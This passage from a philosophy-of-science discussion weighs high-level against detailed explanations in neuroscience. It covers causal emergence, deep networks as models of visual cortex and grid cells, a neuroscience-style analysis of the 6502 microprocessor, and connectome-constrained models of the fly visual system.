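Daniel Weiskopf argued in 2011 that the mapping demand is too strict for psychology. Cognitive models divide an ability into operations such as storing, comparing and retrieving. The brain may use widely scattered tissue for one operation, and the same tissue may take part in several operations. In that case the model's parts would not correspond to the brain's parts, but Weiskopf thinks the model can still explain the ability. Researchers can use it to predict what would happen if a stimulus or an operation were different, and they can test those predictions.

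One of Weiskopf's examples is a network by John Hummel and Irving Biederman that recognises objects from the arrangement of their parts. The network keeps track of which features belong to which part by making the units for those features fire at the same moment. It synchronises the units through special links that act instantly. No connection in a brain could act instantly, and Weiskopf regards the links as a useful fiction that stands in for whatever synchronises the cells in a real brain.

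In the same year, Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued against this kind of view. They held that cognitive models are sketches of mechanisms, with gaps that neuroscience should fill. The two sides disagree less than they seem to if a "part" of a mechanism can be spread across the brain, as long as one can identify it and intervene on it. In his 2014 paper, Craver includes attractors among the structures that might count as explanatory, so the account of the dyslexia network could pass his test even though no single unit corresponds to a basin.

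The instant links are a harder case. They are harmless if real delays are short compared with the time window in which firing counts as simultaneous. If the delays are long, groups of cells could fall out of step, and the network would no longer explain how features stay together. Weiskopf's defence therefore works for fictions that could be replaced with accurate details without changing the phenomenon being explained. The same condition applies to the false details in the simulated fluid.

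Mapping also helps to choose between two cognitive models that predict the same behaviour using different operations, which Weiskopf's criteria don't do. Evidence from inside the brain can help with that choice only if the models' operations correspond to something there, even if it is scattered.

### Measuring the advantage of a high-level account

Sober's view that the choice of level is a matter of taste would be wrong if we could measure which level better describes a system's causes. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed such a measure in 2013 and developed it in the 2017 paper *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*. The measure, effective information, is the amount of information, in bits, that a system's present state gives about its next state when someone sets the present state to each possible value equally often.

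Take a system with four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three. From the fourth, it always stays where it is. If we set the system to each state equally often, all four turn up equally often at the next step, so without knowing the starting state our uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If we know that it started in one of the first three, we still cannot tell which of three states comes next, an uncertainty of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. If it started in the fourth, there is no uncertainty. The effective information is

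2 − (¾ × 1.585) = 0.81 bits

We can group the first three states as A and call the fourth B. A always leads to A, and B to B. If we set the system to A and B equally often, our uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit before we know the starting state and zero after, so the effective information is 1 bit, which is higher than for the four-state description. Hoel calls this causal emergence, and takes it to show that a high-level description can carry more causal information than the low-level one.

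Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee criticised the measure in 2022. One of their objections is that the requirement to use every state equally often comes from the measure and not from the system. In the example, it changes what we do to the system when we change the description. With four states, we set the fourth a quarter of the time. With two, we set it half the time. If we use the second set of frequencies for the four-state description (a half for the fourth state and a sixth for each of the others), the result is

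1.79 − (½ × 1.585) = 1 bit

which is the same as for the grouped description. If we use the original frequencies for both, both score 0.81. The apparent gain comes entirely from the change in how often we set each state.

Hoel can reply that this is intended. He compares a high-level description to a code that makes better use of a noisy telephone line, and choosing a code means choosing how often to send each signal. But no sender chooses how often each of a brain's states occurs. The comparison therefore supports a claim about how best to control a system or send signals through it more than a claim about which of its levels does the causing.

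Eberhardt and Lee also object that the measure can favour groups whose members have different effects. Suppose we change the third state so that it moves to the fourth 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The four-state description now scores 0.73 bits and the grouped one 0.89, so the measure still recommends grouping. But the instruction "set the system to A" has become ambiguous. Someone who carries it out with the first state has no chance of reaching B at the next step, and someone who uses the third has a 10% chance. The measure averages over the difference. (They show, too, that ignoring one variable and then grouping states can give a different result from doing so in the opposite order.)

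Woodward's condition gives the right result for both versions. In the original system, once we know the state is in A, which of the three states it is makes no difference to the next group, so we can leave that detail out. In the altered system, it does make a difference, so we can't. The condition identifies which details we can omit without losing anything about the target. It doesn't produce a score or imply that the grouped description is better than the full one.

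### Different questions about the same peg

Putnam's argument works for the question he asked, but it can fail if the question changes slightly. A steel peg 0.9999 inches wide fits a one-inch hole, but steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, so warming the peg by roughly 8 °C would make it stick if the board stayed cool. An explanation that mentions only the peg's width at room temperature leaves out this effect. To explain why the peg is rigid, or how many times it can pass through the hole before its edges wear down, we need to know about its atoms and the bonds between them.

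For connectionist models too, whether detail can be left out depends on what is being explained. Putnam's argument supports a high-level account of the mixture of reading errors, because the mixture persisted when the network's design and learning rule changed. The special treatment of food words depended on the random starting weights, so the argument doesn't extend to it.

The argument also cannot show that readers' brains have attractors. Even given such evidence, a psychologist cannot rearrange a person's neurons while keeping the attractors fixed to see whether anything changes. Researchers can come much closer to this experiment with a trained network, because they can set any of its activations to a chosen value and run it again.

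## Deep networks as models of vision and navigation

Zipser and Andersen trained a small network on one task and found that its hidden units resembled neurons in the parietal cortex. In the 2010s researchers began to make the same comparison with deep networks, which have several hidden layers and can process photographs. They concentrated on the visual areas that recognise objects and on a group of cells that help an animal keep track of where it is. In both cases, networks trained only to perform a task came to resemble recorded neurons. Critics then asked whether training on the task had caused the resemblance.

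### Predicting neurons in the visual cortex

Monkeys and people recognise objects using a chain of brain areas called the ventral visual stream. Neurons in V1, the first of these areas, respond mainly to edges. V4 lies in the middle, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) comes last. Activity in IT distinguishes a chair from a car even when the object moves, turns or changes size. By 2014 researchers could predict the responses of V1 neurons fairly well, but not those of neurons in V4 or IT.

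Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, looked for networks that were good at recognising objects and then checked whether the activity inside those networks predicted neural responses. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques while the monkeys viewed 5,760 images, each for a tenth of a second. The images showed objects from eight categories, such as boats, faces and tables, at many sizes, positions and angles and against unrelated backgrounds.

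The networks were convolutional, which means that each layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image. No unit in such a network corresponds to a particular neuron, so the researchers built a "synthetic neuron" for each recording site from a weighted sum of the network's units. Suppose there are only two units, and weights of 30 and −10 best fit the site's responses to one set of images. If a new image gives the units activations of 0.8 and 0.5, the predicted response is

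(30 × 0.8) + (−10 × 0.5) = 19

pulses per second. The researchers compared such predictions with the recorded responses to images that they had not used to find the weights.

The score is the percentage of the explainable variation in a site's responses that the predictions account for. A neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next, so no model can predict everything. If predictions and recordings have a correlation of 0.6, the predictions account for 0.6², or 36%, of the variation. If only 75% of the variation is repeatable, and therefore explainable, the score is 0.36/0.75, or 48%. The score for a whole area is the median over its sites.

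Yamins and colleagues first tested thousands of small networks and found that those that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with random settings and 0.78 among 2,043 that a search procedure had selected for recognition. The filter weights were random numbers within ranges that the search could adjust, so the relationship did not depend on back-propagation.

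They then built a larger network with four layers and selected it using entirely different objects and backgrounds. It recognised the test objects about as well as people did. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in IT, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below predicted 51.7% of it in V4, compared with 34.1% for the best alternative.

Recognising objects requires separating categories, which IT neurons also do, so the network might have resembled IT only in this respect. To test this, the researchers used a hypothetical model that identified every object's category perfectly. It predicted IT responses significantly less well than the network did and accounted for almost none of the variation in V4. They concluded that two constraints had shaped these areas: the need to recognise objects and the visual system's arrangement in successive layers.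 This explanation is at Marr's top level, which concerns what the system has to compute.

### What happened as networks improved

Better recognition does not always mean a better match to the brain, so progress in computer vision does not automatically produce better models of IT. Researchers could track the match on Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict neural recordings and behaviour. Brain-Score had received more than 200 networks by 2022.

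The relationship did not last. In 2025 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf, who had helped to create Brain-Score, reported results from more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. As the networks and their training sets grew, agreement with behaviour kept improving, but the fit to neurons levelled off. The same year, Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre reported in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that, on three benchmarks, agreement between networks and primates had stopped improving and in some cases was getting worse as networks approached or exceeded human accuracy. Linsley and Serre had already found in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms* (2023) that larger and more accurate networks were relying on strategies increasingly unlike those of people.

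Recognition performance therefore helped identify good models of IT among the weaker networks of 2014, but it does not distinguish well among strong networks. One explanation is that a network can gain its last few points of accuracy from regularities in photographs that primates do not use.

Researchers have also questioned whether the order of a network's layers matches the order of the visual areas. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans of people looking at pictures. A network with a separate branch for each area could predict activity in V1 to V4 without building the later areas' features from the earlier ones. So a layered network's success in predicting these areas does not prove that the brain processes images in the same series of steps.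 Which layer best predicts each area also depends partly on what the network has learned. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, a later layer usually predicted V4 best and an earlier one V1. But the same layer was best for both areas in an untrained network and in networks trained on a few tasks such as finding edges.

### Scores that do not test how a network sees

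Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argued that high scores are weak evidence that a network sees as people do. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, but the two work differently. Brain-Score averages over all the images in a test, so it does not show which image features produce a good prediction. Researchers have to change one feature at a time to find out.

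The main example is shape and texture. In ordinary photographs, things shaped like an elephant also have an elephant's skin. If a neuron responds to the elephant's shape and a network's unit responds to its skin texture, their responses to these photographs rise and fall together, so the unit predicts the neuron well. The prediction would fail on a picture that separates shape from texture, but most of the tests include few such pictures.

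Marin Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding small patches of pixels to photographs so that a patch's location revealed the object's category. A network trained on these photographs learned to use the patches. The researchers then compared it with monkey IT using representational similarity analysis, which measures how differently a system responds to the images in each pair and checks whether the same pairs produce similar responses in both systems. When categories that produce similar responses in IT had patches close together, the network's score matched that of networks trained on natural photographs, even though it used patches that the monkeys' brains did not use to recognise objects.

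The weighted sum that Yamins and colleagues used can also fit brain activity too easily. Bowers and colleagues cite evidence that untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predict brain activity relatively well. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found that networks whose activity varies in more independent ways predict neurons better, regardless of their training. More varied features make it easier to find a weighted sum that fits. The data are also limited. At the time, Brain-Score's IT ranking used data from three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. One network scored 0.783 on one set of V1 recordings, placing it in the top ten, but 0.245 on another, placing it outside the top 110.

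Experiments on behaviour provide the most direct evidence that networks see differently. Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave pictures of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin to people and to networks. People saw a cat. A standard network classified one such picture as an elephant with 64% confidence and did not include a cat among its top three answers. Other experiments found further differences:

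- People and networks learned to classify new objects by their shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other features at all. Networks preferred those features, even after the researchers had trained them to favour shape.
- Nicholas Baker and colleagues showed networks silhouettes, which have no texture. Networks coped better when the parts of a silhouette were rearranged than when its outline was jagged. People showed the opposite pattern, because they rely on the overall shape.
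- People who had learned objects made of a few lines noticed when one line moved from above its neighbour to below it. Networks missed the change, even after training on such relations.

Some of this evidence is out of date. In 2023 Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, a very large vision network, chose shape over texture in 87% of pictures where the two conflicted. People do so in about 96%, and most earlier networks did so in only 20–30%. Deep networks therefore need not prefer texture. But choosing shape in these pictures does not show that a network represents the whole shape as people do, which is what the silhouette experiment tests. The improvement also supports the point about scores, since large networks became more like people in this respect while the fit to neurons levelled off.

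### Abstract mechanisms and hard tasks

Supporters of the networks have two replies that concern explanation directly. In the first, Cao and Yamins (*Explanatory models in neuroscience*, 2021) accept that an explanatory model must map onto a mechanism, but argue that critics apply this requirement at the wrong level of detail. They note that neuroscientists who record from the visual cortex already ignore most of a cell's chemistry and count its pulses. At that level, a neuron's firing rate depends on its inputs in roughly the way a unit's activation does. The objection that this description is too crude would therefore also apply to much of the experimental research on vision.

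Cao and Yamins add two conditions. The model must be "runnable", meaning it includes enough of the causal structure to produce the behaviour from an actual image. A diagram of boxes and arrows fails this condition. Researchers must also compare a model with a brain by the same method they would use to compare two brains. One monkey's IT does not match another's neuron by neuron, so researchers have to look for a transformation, such as a weighted sum, that turns the activity of one into that of the other. Rejecting a network for needing such a transformation would be unfair, because a second monkey needs one too.

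This is a good answer to the complaint that the units are not neurons. It is less effective against Bowers and colleagues, because the kind of transformation that maps one monkey's neural responses onto another's can also map the responses of a network that uses a shortcut onto a monkey's. We have independent reasons, such as shared ancestry and anatomy, to think that two monkeys' brains work alike. We lack those reasons for a network, so the same prediction score is weaker evidence that it works like a monkey's brain.

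In their second reply, made in the companion paper, Cao and Yamins argue that a network and a brain should resemble each other because a difficult task has few possible solutions. A system can tell ten photographs apart by the colour of a single pixel, or in countless other ways. Most of those ways fail when the system has to recognise a chair at any angle, in any light and against any background. If a brain and a network both solve such a task, they have probably found similar solutions. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle, because the set of solutions shrinks as the difficulty grows. It would explain why a network could predict responses in IT without having been fitted to them.

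The principle depends on the network and the brain facing the same task. Bowers and colleagues doubt that the human visual system evolved to classify images. It also has to guide reaching and support reasoning about how objects are arranged, and it evolved from earlier systems under changing pressures. A task's difficulty also depends on the system performing it. Researchers have trained standard networks to assign about a million images of random noise to 1,000 arbitrary categories, which people could never do. With that much memory, a network can solve tasks in ways that a person can't.

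The simplest version of the principle implies that the most accurate recognisers should be the most alike and should resemble the brain most closely, which fits poorly with the recent results on accuracy. A supporter can reply that labelling internet photographs does not pose the right kind of difficulty. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, accept much of the criticism but want to keep deep learning and give networks problems closer to those that vision evolved to solve, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled actions. The principle can then be tested, because networks trained on such tasks should fit neural data better than equally large networks trained on labels. But the explanation then depends on knowing what vision is for, and Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, argue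 that researchers often do not know which human functions a model should reproduce.

A 2019 experiment by Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo offers better support for the networks than scores on photographs do. They used a network to design unnatural images that should make chosen V4 sites in monkeys fire as strongly as possible. Many sites responded more strongly to these images than to any natural image they tested. A network that predicted V4 only because of coincidences in ordinary photographs would probably have failed. The experiment shows that the network's description of what drives V4 extends beyond the images used to fit it, but not that the network recognises objects as a monkey does.

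### Judging a programme instead of a network

In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) defend the whole approach rather than any one network. They follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists cannot directly refute the central assumptions of a research programme. When a prediction fails, they change some other assumption. Lakatos judged a programme by whether these changes lead to new discoveries or only explain away the failed predictions.

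On this view, deep networks are a language for stating theories of the brain. A particular network, with its own architecture, training images and learning rule, is one theory and can be false. The preference for texture is evidence against networks trained on standard photographs and a reason to try other images or add feedback connections. Doerig and colleagues argue that the programme has been highly productive by Lakatos's standard.

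This is a reasonable defence of continuing the research, but it does not support the claim that a particular network explains IT, since a productive programme can contain many false theories. Bowers and colleagues could also accept that networks are a useful language and still say that the field has used the wrong tests to choose between theories. They mention networks outside the deep-learning tradition, such as Hummel and Biederman's model of object recognition, that account for experiments on shape but cannot be included in the rankings because they do not take photographs as input.

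### Adding a simulated V1

Crick's complaint suggests making a network more like the brain in one respect and seeing whether anything improves. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues did this with VOneNet. They replaced the first layer of a standard network with a simulation of V1 and trained the remaining layers as usual.

VOneNet's simulated V1 contains filters that respond to edges. Training cannot change these filters, and their preferred angles, sizes and spacings follow distributions that neuroscientists have measured in monkeys. The simulation includes both main types of V1 cell: simple cells, whose responses depend on an edge's exact position, and complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. It also adds random variation to each response, like the variation in real neurons. VOneNet reproduces typical properties of V1 cells but, unlike models built on measured wiring, does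 not copy the connections of any actual brain.

The researchers tested whether VOneNet was harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which make changes to an image's pixels that a person would hardly notice but that are calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of images that ResNet-50, a standard network, classified correctly with and without the simulated V1.

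| Images | Standard network | With simulated V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.6 | 71.7 |
| Attacked | 16.4 | 51.1 |
| Corrupted by blur, noise, weather and similar effects | 38.8 | 40.0 |

The added biology made the network much more resistant to attacks, made little difference to how it handled ordinary image corruption, and slightly reduced its accuracy on unaltered images. The random variation contributed most to the resistance. Randomness can make a network look robust by disrupting the attacker's calculations, so the researchers averaged those calculations over several noisy runs.

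Details from V1 can therefore matter for explaining the effect of tiny changes to an image, even if they hardly matter for accuracy on clear photographs. This is evidence against the view that a high-level account of vision can always ignore how neurons work. It does not show that more detail is generally better, because the researchers included only a few properties of V1. It also does not show that people resist these attacks because their neurons are noisy. That claim would need evidence that changing the noise in V1 changes what an animal sees.

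### Grid cells

The second case is navigation. A rat can find its way back to its nest in the dark by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. If it walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north, it is 5 metres from where it started and can return in a straight line. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser's laboratory described neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex that seem suited to this. Each neuron fires at many places in a room, arranged like the points where the lines cross on triangular graph paper. The Mosers called these neurons grid cells. Neighbouring grid cells usually share a spacing, and the cells fall into a few groups, or modules, with different spacings. Grid cells differ from place cells, which lie in the nearby hippocampus and often fire in just one part of a room.

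In 2018 two groups reported that networks trained to navigate developed grid-like patterns of activity. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks, whose hidden units also receive their own earlier activity, to report their position from their speed and direction. Some hidden units fired in regular patterns across the space. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal which way the head points. About a quarter of the units in one layer resembled grid cells.

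The obvious interpretation was that a network develops grid cells when it learns path integration. This would explain grid cells by their task, as Yamins and colleagues had explained IT. It would also be impressive, since triangular patterns are unusual and nobody had designed the units to produce them.

### More than 11,000 trained networks

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this interpretation in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, the training procedure and how the network had to report its position. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those had even one unit that resembled a grid cell.

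Whether grid patterns appeared depended most on how the researchers represented position in the correct answers. A network can output a position as two coordinates or as the activity of simulated place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues found grid patterns when each place cell had a central area of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition, both of suitable width. Networks that output coordinates, or used place cells without the ring, did not develop proper grids. The patterns also disappeared when the researchers gave the place cells more realistic variety, with fields of different sizes and several fields per cell.

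A short calculation shows why the ring is so important. We can describe any place cell's activity as a sum of waves across the room, some long and some short. For a simple bump of width σ, the strength of a wave with frequency k is

exp(−σ²k²/2)

This is largest when k is zero, so the strongest wave is infinitely long and does not repeat. Now subtract a wider bump with the same total activity and twice the variance, which creates the ring. The strength becomes

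exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−σ²k²)

This is zero when k is zero and largest when k is about 1.18/σ, a wavelength of about 5.3σ. If σ is 12 centimetres, the strongest wave repeats every 64 centimetres. A network with limited resources does best to represent the strongest waves, so its hidden units develop patterns that repeat at that distance. Three such waves at angles of 60° add up to a triangular grid whose points are about 74 centimetres apart.

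The grid's spacing therefore follows from a width that the modeller chose, so a network of this kind has not predicted the spacing in a rat's brain. A single width also does not produce several modules.

### The answer from Sorscher and colleagues

Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues, whose group had trained some of the networks in question, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators*. They did not dispute that the representation of position matters, which their 2019 theory had predicted using the same kind of wave analysis as the calculation above. The theory also explains the triangles. Many combinations of the strongest waves would work equally well if hidden units could have negative activity, but the triangular one is best when activity cannot fall below zero.

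According to Sorscher and colleagues, grid patterns appeared reliably under the conditions where the theory predicted them and were absent where it predicted they would be. If so, the 10% figure is less damaging than it sounds, because a percentage from a large set of simulations depends on how many of them use each setting. If someone tries to boil water at a hundred different temperatures, and only ten are above 100 °C, the success rate will be low even though water boils reliably above that temperature.

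The reply successfully defends the explanation of the networks. Someone who knows the theory can predict which networks will develop grids and what would happen if the place cells were different. The reply does not restore the original claim that path integration by itself produces grid cells, because the theory needs a further assumption about what the entorhinal cortex learns from. Evidence for that assumption has to come from the brain. In young rats, place cells appear before stable grid cells, so place cells could serve as a training signal. But known place cells do not have uniform fields with the required rings of inhibition, so this part of the explanation is still doubtful.

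Researchers on both sides have since looked for better assumptions. In 2023 Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues trained a network without simulated place cells and obtained several modules of grid cells. They chose training data and an objective that reflected properties a good code for position should have. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) derives modules of triangular grid cells mathematically from the assumptions that a step in a given direction must change the code consistently wherever the animal starts, that firing cannot be negative, that total activity is limited, and that the code must distinguish nearby positions precisely. Such assumptions are easier to examine than a trained network's settings because each comes with a reason why it should hold for a brain. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that deep learning would not produce accurate models of the brain without many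 assumptions of this kind, and their 2023 network is consistent with that.

### What a good fit to neurons supports

A high score supports the claim that a network's units, suitably combined, contain much of the information in the recorded neurons for the kinds of images tested. Such a network is useful even if nobody understands it, because researchers can use it to predict and even control neural activity. But critics say that using it as an explanation is "replacing one black box with another". Thompson examines this complaint in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. She argues that since researchers can inspect all of a network's weights and activations, whether it is a black box depends on which question they want to answer.

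To claim that the task explains the neurons, researchers have to vary both the task and anything else that might make the network resemble them. Yamins and colleagues went some way towards this by comparing thousands of networks and ruling out category labels as the only cause. Schaeffer and colleagues went further for grid cells, and found that a choice about the network's output mattered more than the navigation task. The format of the inputs and outputs also accounted for part of the resemblance between Zipser and Andersen's hidden units and real neurons.

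Researchers who claim that a network and the brain share a mechanism have to say which features the two have in common. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues point out in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that a modeller can claim that the brain shares a network's layers without claiming that it shares the learning rule. Each such claim needs its own test. They describe one by Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love, who mapped recorded brain activity onto a network's layers and checked whether the network could still categorise objects. Even with activity from early visual areas, it could do so only when they mapped the activity onto a late layer. This is evidence against a one-to-one match between layers and visual areas, although the late layers might still resemble the visual system as a whole.

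Researchers can also remove units from a network and see what it can no longer do. Vemund Schøyen, Mikkel Lepperød and colleagues did this in 2023 with a network that had learned path integration and contained units resembling grid cells. The network could still keep track of its position without the units most like grid cells, but not without a group of units that mostly fired in stripes.

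## A microprocessor and a fly brain known in full detail

Neuroscientists have long removed parts of brains to see what an animal can no longer do, much as Schøyen and Lepperød's group removed units from a network. When such experiments fail to explain a brain, it is easy to blame missing data, since nobody can record every neuron or test every connection. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ruled out that explanation by applying neuroscience methods to a computer chip whose workings they knew completely.

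### The chip

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Atari's video game console used a nearly identical version. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the casings of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) were connected. A simulation based on this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it is accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall starting up, with nobody playing, and treated each game as a separate behaviour.

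Engineers already have a good explanation of this chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this explanation.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

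They damaged the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

None of the 186 specialise in Donkey Kong, though a researcher who found this pattern in a brain might conclude that some do. The 186 belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that do the same job whatever the game. Suppose the damage affects only the part of an adder that carries a digit into the next column. In binary, 4 + 3 is 100 + 011, which requires no carrying, so the adder still gives 7. But 5 + 3 is 101 + 011, which requires a carry, so the damaged adder gives 110, or 6, instead of 8. If only one game happens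 to need such a sum while it starts up, only that game fails.

Recordings from the chip were misleading in similar ways. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve impulse. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as some neurons respond to brightness, but the five they presented had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation.

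They also tested Granger causality, a method that checks whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's. It detected that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

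The most sophisticated analysis summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six signals. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of how the chip works, but finding them did not reveal what it computes.

### Does detail fail to explain, or did the methods fail?

These results can be read as showing that low-level detail does not explain how a system works. The simulation reproduces the chip's behaviour transistor by transistor, yet nobody would learn how a processor works by watching it. Engineers explain the processor in terms of registers and adders and say little about individual transistors. Jonas and Kording looked at every part of the chip and still did not find this explanation, so Crick's advice to look inside the brain is incomplete.

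Jonas and Kording mainly blame the methods. They write that neuroscientists could understand a processor but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". They suggest controlling which instructions the chip executes during a lesion experiment, looking for specific circuits such as adders, and developing methods that can detect a hierarchy of parts. If the chip only added numbers, the damaged adder described above would give wrong answers exactly when a digit had to be carried, and its function would be much easier to recognise.

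The experiment supports this second reading better. Complete data and a set of standard methods were not enough, but the experiment doesn't show that better methods would fail on the same data. The simulation, and therefore every lesion, also depended on the wiring diagram. Still, researchers with better methods would use the transistor data to explain the chip in terms of adders and registers. That is a high-level description of what groups of transistors do, so the first reading is partly right.

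A defender of the methods could reply that they suit brains better than chips, since typical neurons have far more inputs than transistors do and healthy brain regions can take over from damaged ones. Jonas and Kording acknowledge such differences but point out that the chip should be easier to understand in other respects, because it has one type of transistor, few modules and no randomness. A better reason for caution is that they studied the chip only while three games were starting up, which exercises only a small part of what a processor can do.

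### A model built from the wiring of a fly

Jonas and Kording had full data but no hypothesis about what the chip was computing. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues combined detailed wiring with such a hypothesis in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), which modelled the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion. The connectome, or wiring diagram, comes from electron microscope images, which show where the synapses are but not how strong each one is or how quickly each cell responds.

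The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. The researchers combined reconstructions of small regions and repeated the resulting pattern across the eye, so the model represents a standardised fly rather than one animal. Each neuron is very simple. Its voltage moves towards the sum of its inputs plus a resting level, at a speed set by a time constant, and it affects other cells only when its voltage is above zero. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses times a scale factor for that pair of cell types. To decide whether a connection excites or inhibits, the researchers usually used data on the chemicals that cells release.

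This left 734 unknown numbers: 65 resting levels, 65 time constants (one cell type counts twice) and 604 scale factors. A network of about this size would have roughly 2.2 billion if the wiring were unknown. The researchers used back-propagation to find values that let the network estimate the direction and speed of movement in clips from the animated film *Sintel*. They did not claim that flies learn this way, so Crick's objection to back-propagation does not apply. They did assume that a real fly's cells have properties suited to detecting motion.

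Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies, which they had not used in training. Some cells in the fly respond more strongly when light increases, and others when it decreases. The versions' median prediction of this preference was right for all 32 cell types where it was known, and the single best version was right for 30. The model correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the cells providing their input do not detect motion. It wrongly predicted that Tm4 cells would respond to brightening, and it suggested that TmY3 cells, which nobody had tested, might detect motion.

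The trained model also offers an explanation of how a T4 cell detects direction. Light on one side of the area it responds to excites the cell quickly, while light on the other side inhibits it after a delay. Suppose an edge takes 50 milliseconds to cross from one side to the other and the inhibition takes another 50 to arrive. If the edge reaches the excitatory side first, the excitation comes at 0 milliseconds and the inhibition at 100, so the cell has time to respond. If the edge moves the other way, both arrive at 50 milliseconds and largely cancel. (These times are invented, but the mechanism agrees with recordings from real T4 cells.)

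### Which ingredients the fly model needed

The model combined measured wiring, a task and simplified neurons. To test whether the task mattered, Lappalainen and colleagues kept the full wiring and the signs of the connections but otherwise gave the neurons and synapses random properties. These networks still predicted well which cells prefer light or dark, but not which cells detect motion or in what direction.

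The researchers also trained networks on the same task with parts of the wiring data removed. Networks given only which cell types connect to which, and left to learn everything else, predicted neural activity poorly. Data on which individual cells connect was enough to predict that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, but predicting the right direction also required the number of synapses. The wiring and the task were therefore both necessary, and how much wiring detail was needed depended on what was being predicted.

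Nobody tested the third ingredient in the same way. The results show that simple neurons are good enough for these predictions, but they don't rule out that more realistic neurons would do better. Lappalainen and colleagues say the model cannot account for electrical synapses or the chemicals that change how a whole circuit behaves.

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) used the same model to test whether a fly's wiring helps a network learn, comparing it with rewired versions in which every cell kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. After five training steps, the error was 0.516 with the real wiring and 0.517 with the rewired versions. The real wiring had done better in an earlier comparison because both networks started with values already trained on it. This is weak evidence that the wiring makes no difference, because five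 or ten steps is very little training and the rewiring moved at most about a third of the connections. The test also measured the speed of learning, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues predicted the activity of neurons.

### How far wiring fixes activity

Their 50 versions had the same wiring and the same task but did not all develop the same mechanism. In real flies, T4c cells prefer upward motion. In some versions the T4c cells did too, in some they preferred downward motion, and in some they had no preference. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than 0.4%. The two groups differed in whether two types of input cell preferred light or dark.

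The best group was the correct one in this case, but choosing a group by such small differences is risky. In 2026, *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* reported that when researchers retrained models of the same pathway, the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the recordings from flies.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the problem in general. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network, which stands for a brain whose connectome is known. The two networks had identical wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. They found that the wiring often does not determine how a network performing a particular task will behave.

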